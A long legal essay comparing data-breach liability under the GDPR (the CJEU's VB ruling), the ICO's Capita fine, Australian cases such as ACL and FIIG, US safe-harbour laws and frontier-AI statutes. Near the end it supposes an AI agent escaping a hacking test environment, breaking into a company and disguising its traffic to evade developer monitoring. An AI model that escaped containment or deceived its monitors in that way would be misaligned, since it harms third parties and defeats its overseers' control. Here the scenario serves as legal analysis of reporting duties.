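One claimant, whom the courts call VB, asked for 1,000 leva, or about €510. She feared that someone would misuse her data in the future, or would blackmail, assault or kidnap her, but she did not allege that any misuse had already happened. If everyone affected had claimed the same sum, the claims would have totalled more than €3 billion.

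The agency produced documents intended to show that it had taken all necessary measures in advance. It also argued that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by outsiders. The administrative court in Sofia dismissed the claim in November 2020, partly because VB had not proved that the agency had failed to adopt security measures. On appeal, VB argued that this put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the GDPR. National courts must follow the CJEU's interpretation, but they decide the disputes themselves.

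### What the CJEU decided

In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the CJEU held that a breach alone does not show that an organisation's security was inadequate. It reasoned that a duty to provide security "appropriate to the risk" creates a system for managing risk and "in no way purports to eliminate the risks of personal data breaches". A duty to demonstrate that the measures were appropriate would also make no sense if the organisation had to prevent every breach.

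Under the judgment, courts must apply the criteria in Articles 24 and 32, which include cost. Those criteria qualify a stricter-sounding phrase in the same paragraph, where the judges wrote that the measures should be intended to avoid a breach "in so far as it is at all possible". Read alone, that phrase would turn almost every preventable incident into an infringement.

National courts must examine a controller's security measures concretely, in two stages. They first identify the risks of a breach, including their likelihood and possible consequences, and then decide whether the measures suited those risks. A controller has some discretion in choosing its safeguards, but the court must look beyond the controller's intentions to how it applied them and what effect they had in practice, so a well-written security policy is a weak defence if nobody followed it.

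The CJEU agreed with VB that the controller bears the burden of proof. The GDPR repeatedly requires controllers to be able to demonstrate their compliance, and the judges applied this requirement to claims for damages. They also reasoned that this burden gives controllers more incentive to prevent breaches, and that the right to compensation would lose much of its value if victims had to prove what was wrong with the controller's systems.

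A controller can try to meet this burden with an expert's report, but judges must still make their own assessment. National law cannot require a report in every case, because other evidence, such as a recent review by an independent authority, may make one unnecessary.

The CJEU rejected the agency's argument about outsiders as a general defence. Under Article 82, a controller escapes liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The court accepted that a crime by hackers is attributable to the controller only if the controller made it possible by neglecting its duties. But the controller must prove that any such neglect did not cause the damage. The payroll company could still defeat the worker's claim over its missing security keys, but in Europe it would have to prove that the attacker had taken over an open session.

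The CJEU also held that fear of misuse can be damage in itself. The preamble to the GDPR lists "loss of control" over personal data among the harms of a breach, and under an earlier ruling the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The claimant must still prove damage, and the national court must check that her fear is well founded in the circumstances. The 6 million people in the Bulgarian database were therefore not automatically entitled to €510 each.

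### When only one side has the logs

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is missing or ambiguous. Suppose the payroll company discovers the theft after two months but keeps its login records for only 30 days. A worker says that the attacker used a stolen password, which a security key would have made useless. The company says that the attacker took over a session that was already open. Without the records, the judge thinks the two accounts are equally likely. The worker loses if he has to prove causation but wins if the company has to disprove it, even though the facts and the standard of care are the same.

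Putting the burden of proof on the claimant also rewards poor record-keeping, because a company without logs is harder to sue. In a European claim for damages, Wyndham's alleged failure to trace an attack would have counted against it.

The choice therefore depends partly on who can produce the evidence most easily, which after a breach is nearly always the organisation, and partly on which mistake is worse. Under the European rule, a careful organisation may have to pay because its records were incomplete or because the attacker erased them. Hindsight bias increases that risk. Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, who advised the CJEU before the ruling, called the result liability for "presumed fault", according to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023). This standard lies between negligence and strict liability, but it would amount to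 strict liability in practice if judges rarely accepted a breached organisation's evidence.

An organisation can protect itself by writing down its reasons in advance. If the payroll company had recorded its estimate of what the night team would cost and save, it would have good evidence that its decision was reasonable. Under Article 32, being certified or following an approved code of conduct also counts in a controller's favour, though neither proves compliance by itself.

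Nine days before the ruling in VB's case, the CJEU decided in *Deutsche Wohnen* that a regulator may impose a GDPR fine only if the infringement was intentional or negligent, as *A busy CJEU*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, explains. A regulator has to establish fault before it can fine, while a controller facing a claim for damages has to prove that its measures were appropriate. Neither kind of case allows strict liability. Damages and fines also have different purposes. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)* (2024), about employees who had mistakenly given personal data to an unauthorised person, described damages as compensatory.

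### Capita's 58 hours

British courts do not have to follow CJEU rulings made after 2020, but the ICO enforces nearly identical versions of Articles 24 and 32. Its decision against Capita, an outsourcing company that administers more than 600 pension schemes, shows in detail how a regulator applies them.

The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) reconstructs the attack, which began when an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file in March 2023.

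| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | The computer downloads the file | |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Capita's software raises a high-priority alert | 0 |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The intruder logs in with an administrator's account | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| 24 March, 18:07 | Capita isolates the computer | 58 hours 7 minutes |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The intruder starts copying data | More than 7 days |
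| 31 March, 00:22 | The intruder begins to deploy ransomware | More than 8 days |

By the time Capita isolated the first computer, the intruder already had access to other parts of the network. The intruder took the data of 6,656,037 people. Depending on the person, the data could include bank details, passport scans, health information or criminal records.

One of the two failures the ICO found was Capita's slow response to alerts. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour, but from November 2022 it did so for fewer than 30% of them in every month up to the attack. It often had only one analyst per shift, although about three would be typical for an organisation of its size.

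Capita objected that the one-hour target was an ambitious internal goal, not a legal duty. The objection has some merit, because treating a company's own targets as law gives companies a reason to set less demanding ones. But the ICO looked at 16 other security services, whose targets for similar alerts averaged just over an hour. It added that even a response within four hours would probably have contained the attack. Capita's delay therefore far exceeded both the usual target and the time in which the attack could probably have been contained.

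The other failure concerned administrators' accounts. When an administrator logs into an ordinary Windows computer, the machine keeps a scrambled version of the password in memory. An intruder who controls that computer can copy the scrambled password and use it to pose as the administrator. The usual remedy is to divide accounts into tiers, so that the most powerful ones work only on the most sensitive servers and leave no scrambled passwords on other machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had recommended this since February 2018, but Capita had neither tiers nor an equivalent.

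Capita's penetration testers had reported the weakness three times, in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023. Capita fixed one instance on 22 March, the day the attack began, and left another open. The tests covered other parts of the business, and Capita said its federated structure made it impossible to analyse the results together. But its own policy required every unit to send test reports to a central security office. Capita ran 139 such tests in the year before the attack, but none on the systems the intruder took data from.

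These reports are good evidence of negligence because they predate the attack, as did the outside assessments that Illuminate ignored. Some of the ICO's reasoning about cost is weaker. It accepted that tiers would be complex and potentially expensive to introduce across such a large network, but considered the expense reasonable given Capita's size and the risk to millions of people. It did not compare figures for the cost and the risk. It also noted that Capita began to introduce tiers, and more than doubled its number of analysts, after the attack. That shows Capita could afford the measures, but not that they had looked worthwhile beforehand. A better indication is that, in September 2022, Capita's managers had already made a case for investing in the alert team.

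The ICO concluded that a prompt response would have prevented the theft. But the infringement did not depend on the theft, because the failures began before it. The ICO found that the failure to answer alerts began in September 2022 at the latest, and that the failure to protect administrators' accounts lasted nearly five years, from the day the GDPR took effect until the attack. The theft did affect the penalty, because the number of people whose data the intruder took made the infringement more serious.

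The case also shows how much a regulator depends on the company's own records, even when it can demand documents. In January 2024 Capita gave figures that added up to about 4 million people, which it revised to 6.7 million in September. In 2025 it told the ICO for the first time that its software had stopped the malicious program immediately. When asked for its latest internal security assessments of the affected units, it provided none. The ICO made its findings on the balance of probabilities and treated such gaps as evidence. For instance, it inferred that Capita had never properly protected its administrators' accounts because nothing showed that it had. A claimant like VB would have been much less likely to get this information.

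### Why the fine fell

In April 2025 the ICO proposed to fine Capita £45 million. In October it settled for £14 million, of which the parent company owed £8 million and its pensions subsidiary £6 million. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) mentions the improvements Capita made after the attack, its support for those affected and its work with other regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. Capita had offered a year of free credit monitoring, which more than 260,000 people activated, according to the ICO. Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal, and the ICO reduced the fine because it settled.

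Capita had argued that fining two companies in one group for the same security system punished it twice. The ICO still fined both because each had its own legal duties, but it made a "significant reduction" to reflect the overlap. It also accepted that the evidence did not show significant actual harm, which made the infringement less grave. These reasons concern Capita's conduct after the attack, the harm that followed and the fairness of the total fine, not the adequacy of its security before the attack.

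The ICO's decision on Capita is more informative for other companies than an FTC settlement, because the ICO names the technical standards that Capita failed to meet and answers the company's objections one by one. Inside Privacy's *ICO fines Capita £14 million over 2023 data breach* draws practical lessons from the decision, such as acting on test results across the whole organisation. Like the FTC's cases, the decision can't show how a regulator treats a breach at a company with sound safeguards. The same is true of the ICO's actions against Advanced Computer Software Group, DPP and 23andMe, which Alston Privacy lists as involving similar failings.

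The £14 million fine comes to about £2.10 for each person whose data the intruder took, while VB asked for about €510 for her fear alone. Claims for damages could therefore cost an organisation far more than a fine, even if only a small share of the victims succeed. By April 2024, 3,973 people had joined a claim against Capita in the High Court. Capita has admitted to the ICO that its security was inadequate, so it has little room to defend that security in court, though it can still dispute what damage each claimant suffered and whether its failures caused it.

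## Australian Clinical Labs and the duty to take reasonable steps

Capita's conduct after the attack helped reduce its fine. Under Australia's Privacy Act, poor conduct after an attack can be a separate breach of the law with its own penalty. Australian Clinical Labs (ACL), the first company to pay civil penalties under the Act, paid separate penalties for its safeguards, its investigation and its delay in telling the regulator.

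### Australian Privacy Principle 11.1

Under Principle 11.1, an organisation that holds personal information must guard it against loss, misuse and unauthorised access or disclosure by taking "such steps as are reasonable in the circumstances". No court had interpreted the part about unauthorised access until October 2025, when Justice Halley of the Federal Court decided *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (2025). The judge expected the relevant circumstances to include

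- the sensitivity of the information,
- the potential harm to individuals,
- the organisation's size and sophistication,
- the cybersecurity environment it operates in, and
- any earlier threats or attacks against it.

In Hand's terms, these factors cover the probability and gravity of the harm but leave out the cost of the precaution. The list is not exhaustive, though, and the regulator also considers cost. *Chapter 11 APP 11 security of personal information*, guidance from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, says that expense or inconvenience excuses an organisation only if the burden is "excessive in all the circumstances". Hand's test would not require a safeguard that costs slightly more than the loss it would avert. The Australian duty could be stricter here, because the burden of that safeguard may not be excessive.

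The Australian test is more lenient than the Sedona Conference's in another respect. Halley drew on earlier company law cases in which judges held that a duty to take reasonable steps does not require the best steps or every reasonable one. The court considers whether the steps taken were reasonable as a whole. Under the Sedona Conference's test, the payroll company must buy the security keys because they save more than they cost. An Australian court could find that the company took reasonable steps without them if its other safeguards were good enough.

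Parliament has since added that reasonable steps include "technical and organisational measures", a phrase also found in the GDPR. According to the OAIC's *Guide to securing personal information*, the addition applies to information held after 11 December 2024, so it did not apply in ACL's case. The change probably makes little difference, since the judgment already covers both ACL's software and its staff training.

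### What ACL bought

Australian Clinical Labs (ACL) is one of Australia's largest private hospital pathology businesses. On 19 December 2021 it bought the assets of Medlab, whose work included prenatal genetic testing, fertility assessments and tests for sexually transmitted diseases. The purchase included Medlab's computer systems, which held information on more than 223,000 people. ACL planned to merge them into its own network or retire them by the end of June 2022.

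Before the purchase, ACL had missed several weaknesses in Medlab's systems. Medlab's server ran a version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting in January 2020. The server's files were unencrypted, and staff could connect remotely without a second login check. Medlab's firewalls deleted their logs after an hour. On or shortly before 25 February 2022, a group called Quantum broke in, demanded a ransom and took 86 gigabytes of data.

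The court found that ACL had failed to take reasonable steps from the day it acquired the systems, about ten weeks before the attack, until 15 July 2022. The finding did not depend on the attack. No buyer can replace a network overnight, but ACL could have examined the systems before it bought them, and Halley counted its failure to find the weaknesses then as part of the breach.

The judge also counted ACL's poor preparation as part of its failure to take reasonable steps. ACL's plans for a cyberattack did not clearly assign responsibilities, and they included steps for technology that Medlab did not use. The Medlab employee whom ACL first put in charge of the response had no training for it and had not seen the plans before. Like the outdated server and the missing encryption, these failings existed before the attack.

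### The investigation and the late notice

On the afternoon of 25 February, ACL called in StickmanCyber, an outside security firm it had used since February 2021. In their note, the attackers threatened to publish Medlab's data within 48 hours. That night StickmanCyber told ACL that it thought the threat was "merely a scare tactic" and suggested preparing a statement that no data had been lost.

StickmanCyber monitored only 3 of the at least 127 computers that the ransomware had reached, and it did not research how Quantum usually operated. It reviewed a single firewall log, about four hours after someone at Medlab had first downloaded the ransom demand. One of Medlab's weak safeguards also damaged the investigation, because the firewalls kept only an hour of activity and the log no longer covered the time of the download.

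| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | StickmanCyber reports its findings |
| 21 March | ACL has concluded that it need not notify the regulator |
| 25 March | The Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, warns ACL of a possible ransomware incident; ACL replies that it does not believe any data has left |
| 16 June | The Centre tells ACL that Medlab's data is on the dark web, and an ACL manager accepts that the company probably has to notify |
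| 10 July | ACL notifies the Commissioner |

Under the Act, an organisation with reasonable grounds to suspect a data breach likely to cause serious harm must assess it reasonably and quickly, and take all reasonable steps to finish the assessment within 30 days. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe such a breach has happened, it must give the Commissioner a statement as soon as practicable.

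Halley found that ACL had failed in both duties. ACL had grounds for suspicion by 2 March, regardless of what its advisers thought. It knew how little they had examined, so it could not reasonably rely on their work alone. ACL admitted that it could have prepared the statement within two or three days of 16 June, but it took 24 days.

Halley based the first finding on what ACL knew in March rather than on the publication of the data in June. An organisation that had examined all 127 computers and still wrongly concluded that nothing was missing might well have met the duty. Luck still plays a part, because Halley held that an organisation can contravene the assessment duty only if a serious breach has occurred. If Quantum had never reached any patient's information, an equally careless assessment would not have broken this rule.

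These duties also apply to an organisation whose safeguards were adequate. The payroll company might be right to refuse the night team and so owe nothing for the theft itself. But it would still face a penalty if it then checked only one laptop, decided nobody had taken anything and told no one.

### How one failure became 223,000 contraventions

ACL and the Commissioner had agreed on the facts and on a penalty of A$5.8 million before the hearing. The court still had to decide whether the facts established the contraventions and whether the amount was appropriate.

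| Failure | Contraventions | Maximum penalty | Penalty imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | 223,000 | A$495 billion | A$4.2 million |
| Inadequate assessment | 1 | A$2.2 million | A$800,000 |
| Late notification | 1 | A$2.2 million | A$800,000 |

The first maximum is so large because Halley counted a separate contravention for each person whose information was on Medlab's systems. The judge relied on the Act's purpose of protecting individuals' privacy and on its wording, which prohibits a serious interference with the privacy of "an individual". At the time, a company could pay up to A$2.22 million for each contravention:

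223,000 × A$2.22 million = A$495 billion

ACL's net profit in the year of the attack was A$178 million, so this maximum was no practical help in setting the penalty. The judge accepted that all 223,000 contraventions came from a single course of conduct. The A$4.2 million penalty works out at about A$19 a person. Parliament has since raised the maximum for one contravention to A$50 million or more, so the theoretical total for a similar case would now exceed A$11 trillion.

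Counting contraventions by person means that a larger incident can bring a larger penalty, even though the company made only one set of mistakes. Strictly, the count depends on how many people's information the company held, which it could have known beforehand, rather than on how many records the attackers took. In ACL's case the two figures were the same. On this reasoning, a company with equally poor security could have committed just as many contraventions without being attacked.

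The actual outcome affects the penalty more directly through another provision, which requires the court to consider any loss or damage. Nobody could quantify the harm to Medlab's patients, but Halley gave weight to the publication of their health and financial information on the dark web.

The judge wrote that the aggravating factors alone would suggest that A$5.8 million was "manifestly inadequate". In mitigation, ACL had a clean record, had cooperated, and had neither acted deliberately nor profited. Its chief executive had apologised, and its board had approved a security improvement programme in July 2021, seven months before the attack. Australian courts generally accept an agreed penalty within the permissible range, because predictable results encourage companies to settle. The A$5.8 million is therefore a poor guide to what a judge would impose after a trial, since it was partly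 negotiated.

### RI Advice and FIIG

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial firms, enforces a different statute, the Corporations Act. The Act requires licensed firms to provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly" and to have adequate systems for managing risk. Judges have interpreted these duties much as they have Principle 11.1.

RI Advice licensed independent financial advisers, whose practices suffered nine security incidents between 2014 and 2020. In one, an intruder had access to a server for several months and compromised the information of several thousand clients. Some practices shared passwords or made no backups. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd* (2022), Justice Rofe wrote that nobody can reduce cybersecurity risk to zero, but that adequate controls can materially reduce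 it to an acceptable level.

The contravention began on 15 May 2018, when RI Advice learned of that long intrusion. The company hired experts and designed a programme of improvements, but most of the practices did not have the measures working well until August 2021. RI Advice admitted it had taken too long. The court imposed no penalty, but ordered the company to have an expert identify any further measures it needed and to pay A$750,000 towards ASIC's costs.

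Rofe also said that the public is entitled to expect adequate security from a financial firm, but that what counts as adequate is a technical matter on which a court will probably need expert evidence. This gives a defendant some protection after a well-publicised breach, when many people will assume that adequate security would have stopped it.

FIIG Securities, which dealt in bonds and held about A$3 billion or more for its clients, paid a penalty. In May 2023 attackers downloaded about 385 gigabytes of its data. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (2026), Justice Derrington wrote that a successful attack does not by itself show that a company failed in its duties, partly because hostile states fund some attackers. FIIG contravened its duties because its security measures were inadequate for more than four years. It stored passwords for powerful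 accounts in files on its network, did not check its security software's alerts daily, and left a known flaw called BlueKeep unpatched for four years.

The agreed facts are detailed enough to imply specific standards, such as passwords of at least 14 characters for powerful accounts, critical patches within 30 days and quarterly reviews of access rights. Allens' *Lessons learned from ASIC's enforcement action against FIIG* (2026), a law firm's note, calls ASIC's approach "increasingly prescriptive". The test did not change between RI Advice and FIIG, but in FIIG ASIC described the expected measures in more detail and obtained a penalty. The list may not suit other firms, because the parties agreed on it for a company of FIIG's size and risks.

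FIIG also broke the law by failing to carry out controls it had adopted. Capita had objected when the ICO cited the company's internal one-hour target, but an Australian financial firm's failure to follow its own policy can in itself break the law.

FIIG admitted only that better measures would have increased its chance of detecting the attack earlier and preventing some or all of the downloads. ASIC (2026) went further in its announcement, saying that adequate measures "would have enabled" FIIG to detect and respond to the breach sooner. FIIG's weaker admission was enough because the contraventions did not require proof that better security would have prevented the theft.

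The outcome did influence the penalty. Derrington counted three contraventions, one for each duty FIIG had breached, although FIIG had warned about 18,000 clients that their data might be compromised. The maximum penalty was A$41.25 million, and the agreed penalty was A$2.5 million. The known financial loss was mostly FIIG's own clean-up cost of about A$1.5 million. The judge said that a higher penalty might have been appropriate if others had suffered identifiable losses. The judge also gave less weight to the length of the contraventions because they had not caused losses throughout that time. That reasoning is open to criticism, because FIIG's clients bore the risk for the whole four years.

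The number of people affected is still a poor predictor of what a company will pay. Cedar News' *Australian watchdog secures $8M Court order against Bendigo and Adelaide, Australia Bank* (2026) concerns a hacker who got into only about 257 customer accounts. The $8M order exceeds ACL's penalty, although ACL's breach involved more than 800 times as many people.

### Medibank and Optus

ACL, RI Advice and FIIG all admitted their contraventions, so the court did not have to resolve a dispute between a regulator and a company over what security was reasonable. The Commissioner's cases against Medibank, a health insurer, and Optus, a telecommunications company, could require it to do so, but neither has yet produced a ruling on reasonable steps.

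The Commissioner sued Medibank in June 2024 over a breach that affected 9.7 million Australians, according to Chambers' *Surge in notification of data breaches likely to cause serious harm*. Medibank allegedly did not require a second login check for remote access and monitored powerful accounts poorly, among other failures. The Optus case began in August 2025. Mondaq's *Data Privacy And Information Security* (2026) reports that the hearing will not be held until 2027 and that the Commissioner's concise statement of the allegations remains unpublished.

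In a separate case, Medibank argued that three reports it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte after its breach were confidential legal documents. It lost, and HSF Kramer's *Commercial Litigation Update* (2026) explains that the Federal Court's appeal judges refused to let it challenge the ruling. Medibank had commissioned the reports partly for legal reasons, but its public statements and its dealings with the financial regulator APRA showed that this was not the main purpose. A company that commissions a review to reassure customers and regulators may therefore have to hand it to the people suing it. Such a review can reveal what the company knew before the attack, although it is written with hindsight.

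## Laws that define reasonable safeguards in advance

ACL and FIIG learned which safeguards a court considered reasonable only after attackers had taken their data. Ohio tried to give companies an answer beforehand in its Data Protection Act of 2018. The Act created a safe harbour that gives a company a defence against lawsuits over a breach if it follows a recognised security framework. Lawmakers who write rules for AI developers face a similar choice between a general duty of care and a written standard. California, New York and Illinois have chosen a written standard, but they leave the developer to write it.

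### Ohio's safe harbour

To use the defence, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a framework listed in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. The list includes

- the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the US agency for technical standards, and some of its more detailed publications,
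- the security assessment framework of FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services,
- the Critical Security Controls of the Center for Internet Security, and
- the international ISO 27000 standards.

Hospitals, banks and other organisations already subject to certain federal security rules can comply with those rules instead. When a framework's publisher revises it, companies have a year to comply with the new version.

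The Act also requires the scale of the programme to suit the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of the available tools. These factors are close to those in the FTC's 2014 statement. A judge therefore still has to decide what is reasonable, but can start from a document that both sides have read.

The defence applies only to tort claims (lawsuits over civil wrongs such as negligence) that blame a breach on a lack of reasonable security controls. The Ohio Legislature explains that a defendant that proves this kind of affirmative defence is not liable for damages. The Act does not protect a company from the FTC or from a customer who sues for breach of contract. It also does not leave a company without a programme worse off, because nobody can sue under the Act itself.

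The company must prove that it qualifies, much as a European controller must prove that its security was appropriate. Suppose the payroll company's framework calls for a second login check for administrators but not overnight monitoring. If the company has the security keys, it can defeat the workers' negligence claims without arguing about what the night team would have cost. If it never bought the keys or an equivalent, it loses the safe harbour, though the workers' claims would still fail on causation.

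Ohio's approach departs from *The T.J. Hooper*, where Hand treated custom only as evidence of care. In Ohio, a company that conforms to an industry framework can win even if the framework omits a cheap precaution that would have stopped the attack. But the programme must be designed to protect against "any anticipated threats", so claimants can still argue that the company ignored a danger it knew about.

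### Texas and exemplary damages

Texas offers less protection under SB 2610, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees, according to the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025). It protects them from exemplary damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation to punish the defendant. According to an analysis by the Texas Legislature, the business must show that it had a suitable programme in place at the time of the breach. The requirements rise with the size of the business. A firm with fewer than 20 employees needs little more than password rules and staff training, while one with 100 or more must follow a recognised framework.

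Suppose a firm with 60 employees loses its customers' data. A jury finds that the customers lost $400,000 and wants to add $600,000 as punishment. If the firm had a suitable cybersecurity programme, it would pay $400,000 in Texas, and nothing in Ohio if the customers had sued in tort.

The Texas law protects businesses even less than this example suggests. Texas courts generally award exemplary damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and a business that maintains a sound security programme is unlikely to be grossly negligent. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* concludes that the law does little to change the risk for Texas businesses. The law firm defends companies in such suits, so it has a reason to want broader protection, but its conclusion seems right.

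There seems to be no published study of whether either law has made companies more secure. Such a study would be difficult because companies don't register their programmes with the state, and they invoke the defence only when somebody sues them. Many also follow these frameworks because their customers or insurers insist on it, so a researcher who found widespread compliance in Ohio could not assume that the Act caused it.

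The incentive may also be small. If a company faces a 1% yearly chance of a breach and would expect to pay $3 million in damages after one, complete protection from those damages is worth $30,000 a year:

$3 million × 1% = $30,000

That would rarely pay for a security programme, but it might persuade a company with most of one already in place to document it and fill the gaps.

### From a duty of care to a published plan

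In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Each developer would also have had to write a safety protocol. A court judging the developer's care would have considered how good the protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. None of these factors would have been conclusive. This applied Hand's approach to AI, treating industry practice as evidence and leaving the final decision to the court.

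Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that critics considered the bill's mandates heavy-handed. Newsom then convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The result was SB 53, which the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

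SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The legislature's introductory findings state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law contains no general duty of reasonable care. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text in a database of AI legislation.

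The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters. They include

- how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk,
- how it reduces such risks and uses outside assessors,
- how it responds to serious incidents, and
- how it manages the risks of using a model internally, including that the model will circumvent oversight.

The last of these covers much of what containment means, but the law sets no minimum level of protection for any of them. The developer chooses its own precautions. If the developer does not follow them, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

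FIIG had also broken the law by failing to carry out its own policies, but it was separately required to have adequate ones. SB 53 puts no such duty on developers, which gives them a reason to promise little. If a developer's framework commits it to sending all traffic leaving a test environment through a monitored gateway, and the logs show traffic taking another route, the attorney general has a clear violation. If the developer promises only "appropriate isolation", the two sides will need experts to argue about what was appropriate, as they would have under the cancelled order against LabMD.

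Publication limits this incentive somewhat, because researchers and customers can compare the frameworks and criticise a vague one. A developer can still weaken its promises, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 also does not provide a safe harbour like Ohio's. It adds to a developer's duties under other laws and removes none of them. A company whose network an AI agent damaged could therefore still sue the developer for negligence, and the developer would not have a complete defence just because it followed its own framework. The company could even use other developers' published frameworks as evidence of industry custom.

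### An agent that breaks out of a test

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased AI agent. The agent finds a flaw in the test environment, reaches the internet, breaks into a small software company and copies 10,000 customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs the company $2 million.

None of the main laws on advanced AI would treat this break-in as a violation by itself. They differ in what an authority would have to prove and in whether the developer would have to report the event.

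| Law | What would make it a violation | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | A lack of reasonable care against critical harm | Probably, within 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | A failure to follow the developer's own framework | Probably not, unless the agent deceived the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Probably the same as in California |
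| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | The same as in California, but only from 2028 | The same as in California |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Inadequate assessment or reduction of serious risks | Probably, if the Act covers an unreleased model |

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law mentions both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, so the agent's conduct was the kind the legislature had in mind, but its consequences were too small to qualify. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, there must be harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the law defines catastrophic risk by reference to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The software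 company's loss would have to be 500 times larger to reach the property threshold, and a fall in its share price would not count.

The break-in might still be reportable if the agent deceived the developer. For example, an agent that disguised its traffic as routine test activity may have used "deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's monitoring. Such deception counts as an incident even if no one is injured, but only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A hacking test is not obviously designed to elicit deception, so the exception might not apply. The developer would be the first to judge whether the deception had raised the risk enough.

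The state might learn of the event in other ways. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law also protects employees responsible for managing such risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has violated it. The public would learn less, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office publishes only anonymised totals.

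SB 1047 had a lower threshold for reporting. It covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt. This would have suited containment breaches better, because an agent that breaks into a small company today may reveal a weakness that would let a more capable agent do far more damage. The authorities can act on that weakness only if they hear about the incident.

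### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature also started with a test of reasonableness. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act it passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 replaced much of this text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's sentence about due care and, like California's law, puts it in the statement of legislative intent.

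The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, the attorney general enforces it and private claimants cannot sue under it. In New York too, the hypothetical software company would therefore have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

Illinois's SB 315 uses California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must report such an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. New York has the same deadline (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Although this deadline is shorter than California's, it probably wouldn't apply to the break-in, which likely falls outside the definition in all three states.

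Illinois goes further than the others by requiring an annual independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a step from transparency to verification. The audits and the duty to publish and follow a framework both begin in 2028, so in 2027 the state cannot penalise a developer for departing from its framework.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. The public and state officials receive a redacted report.

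Such an audit could find a problem before any agent escapes. If the developer promises a monitored gateway in its framework, the auditor can check whether the gateway exists and whether anybody reads its alerts. The auditor has much less to check if the developer promises nothing specific about test environments. When assessing internal controls, the auditor may find that nobody is responsible for containment, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the promised safeguards are strong enough. The developer also chooses the auditor, who may want to be rehired the next year.

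The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Levi and colleagues report. Illinois also lets a developer comply by following federal rules the state has designated as equivalent, which works like a safe harbour. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits.

### Article 55 and the European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act relies more on the regulator's judgement. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models secure. The European Commission can therefore object that a provider's precautions were inadequate even if the provider followed its own plan.

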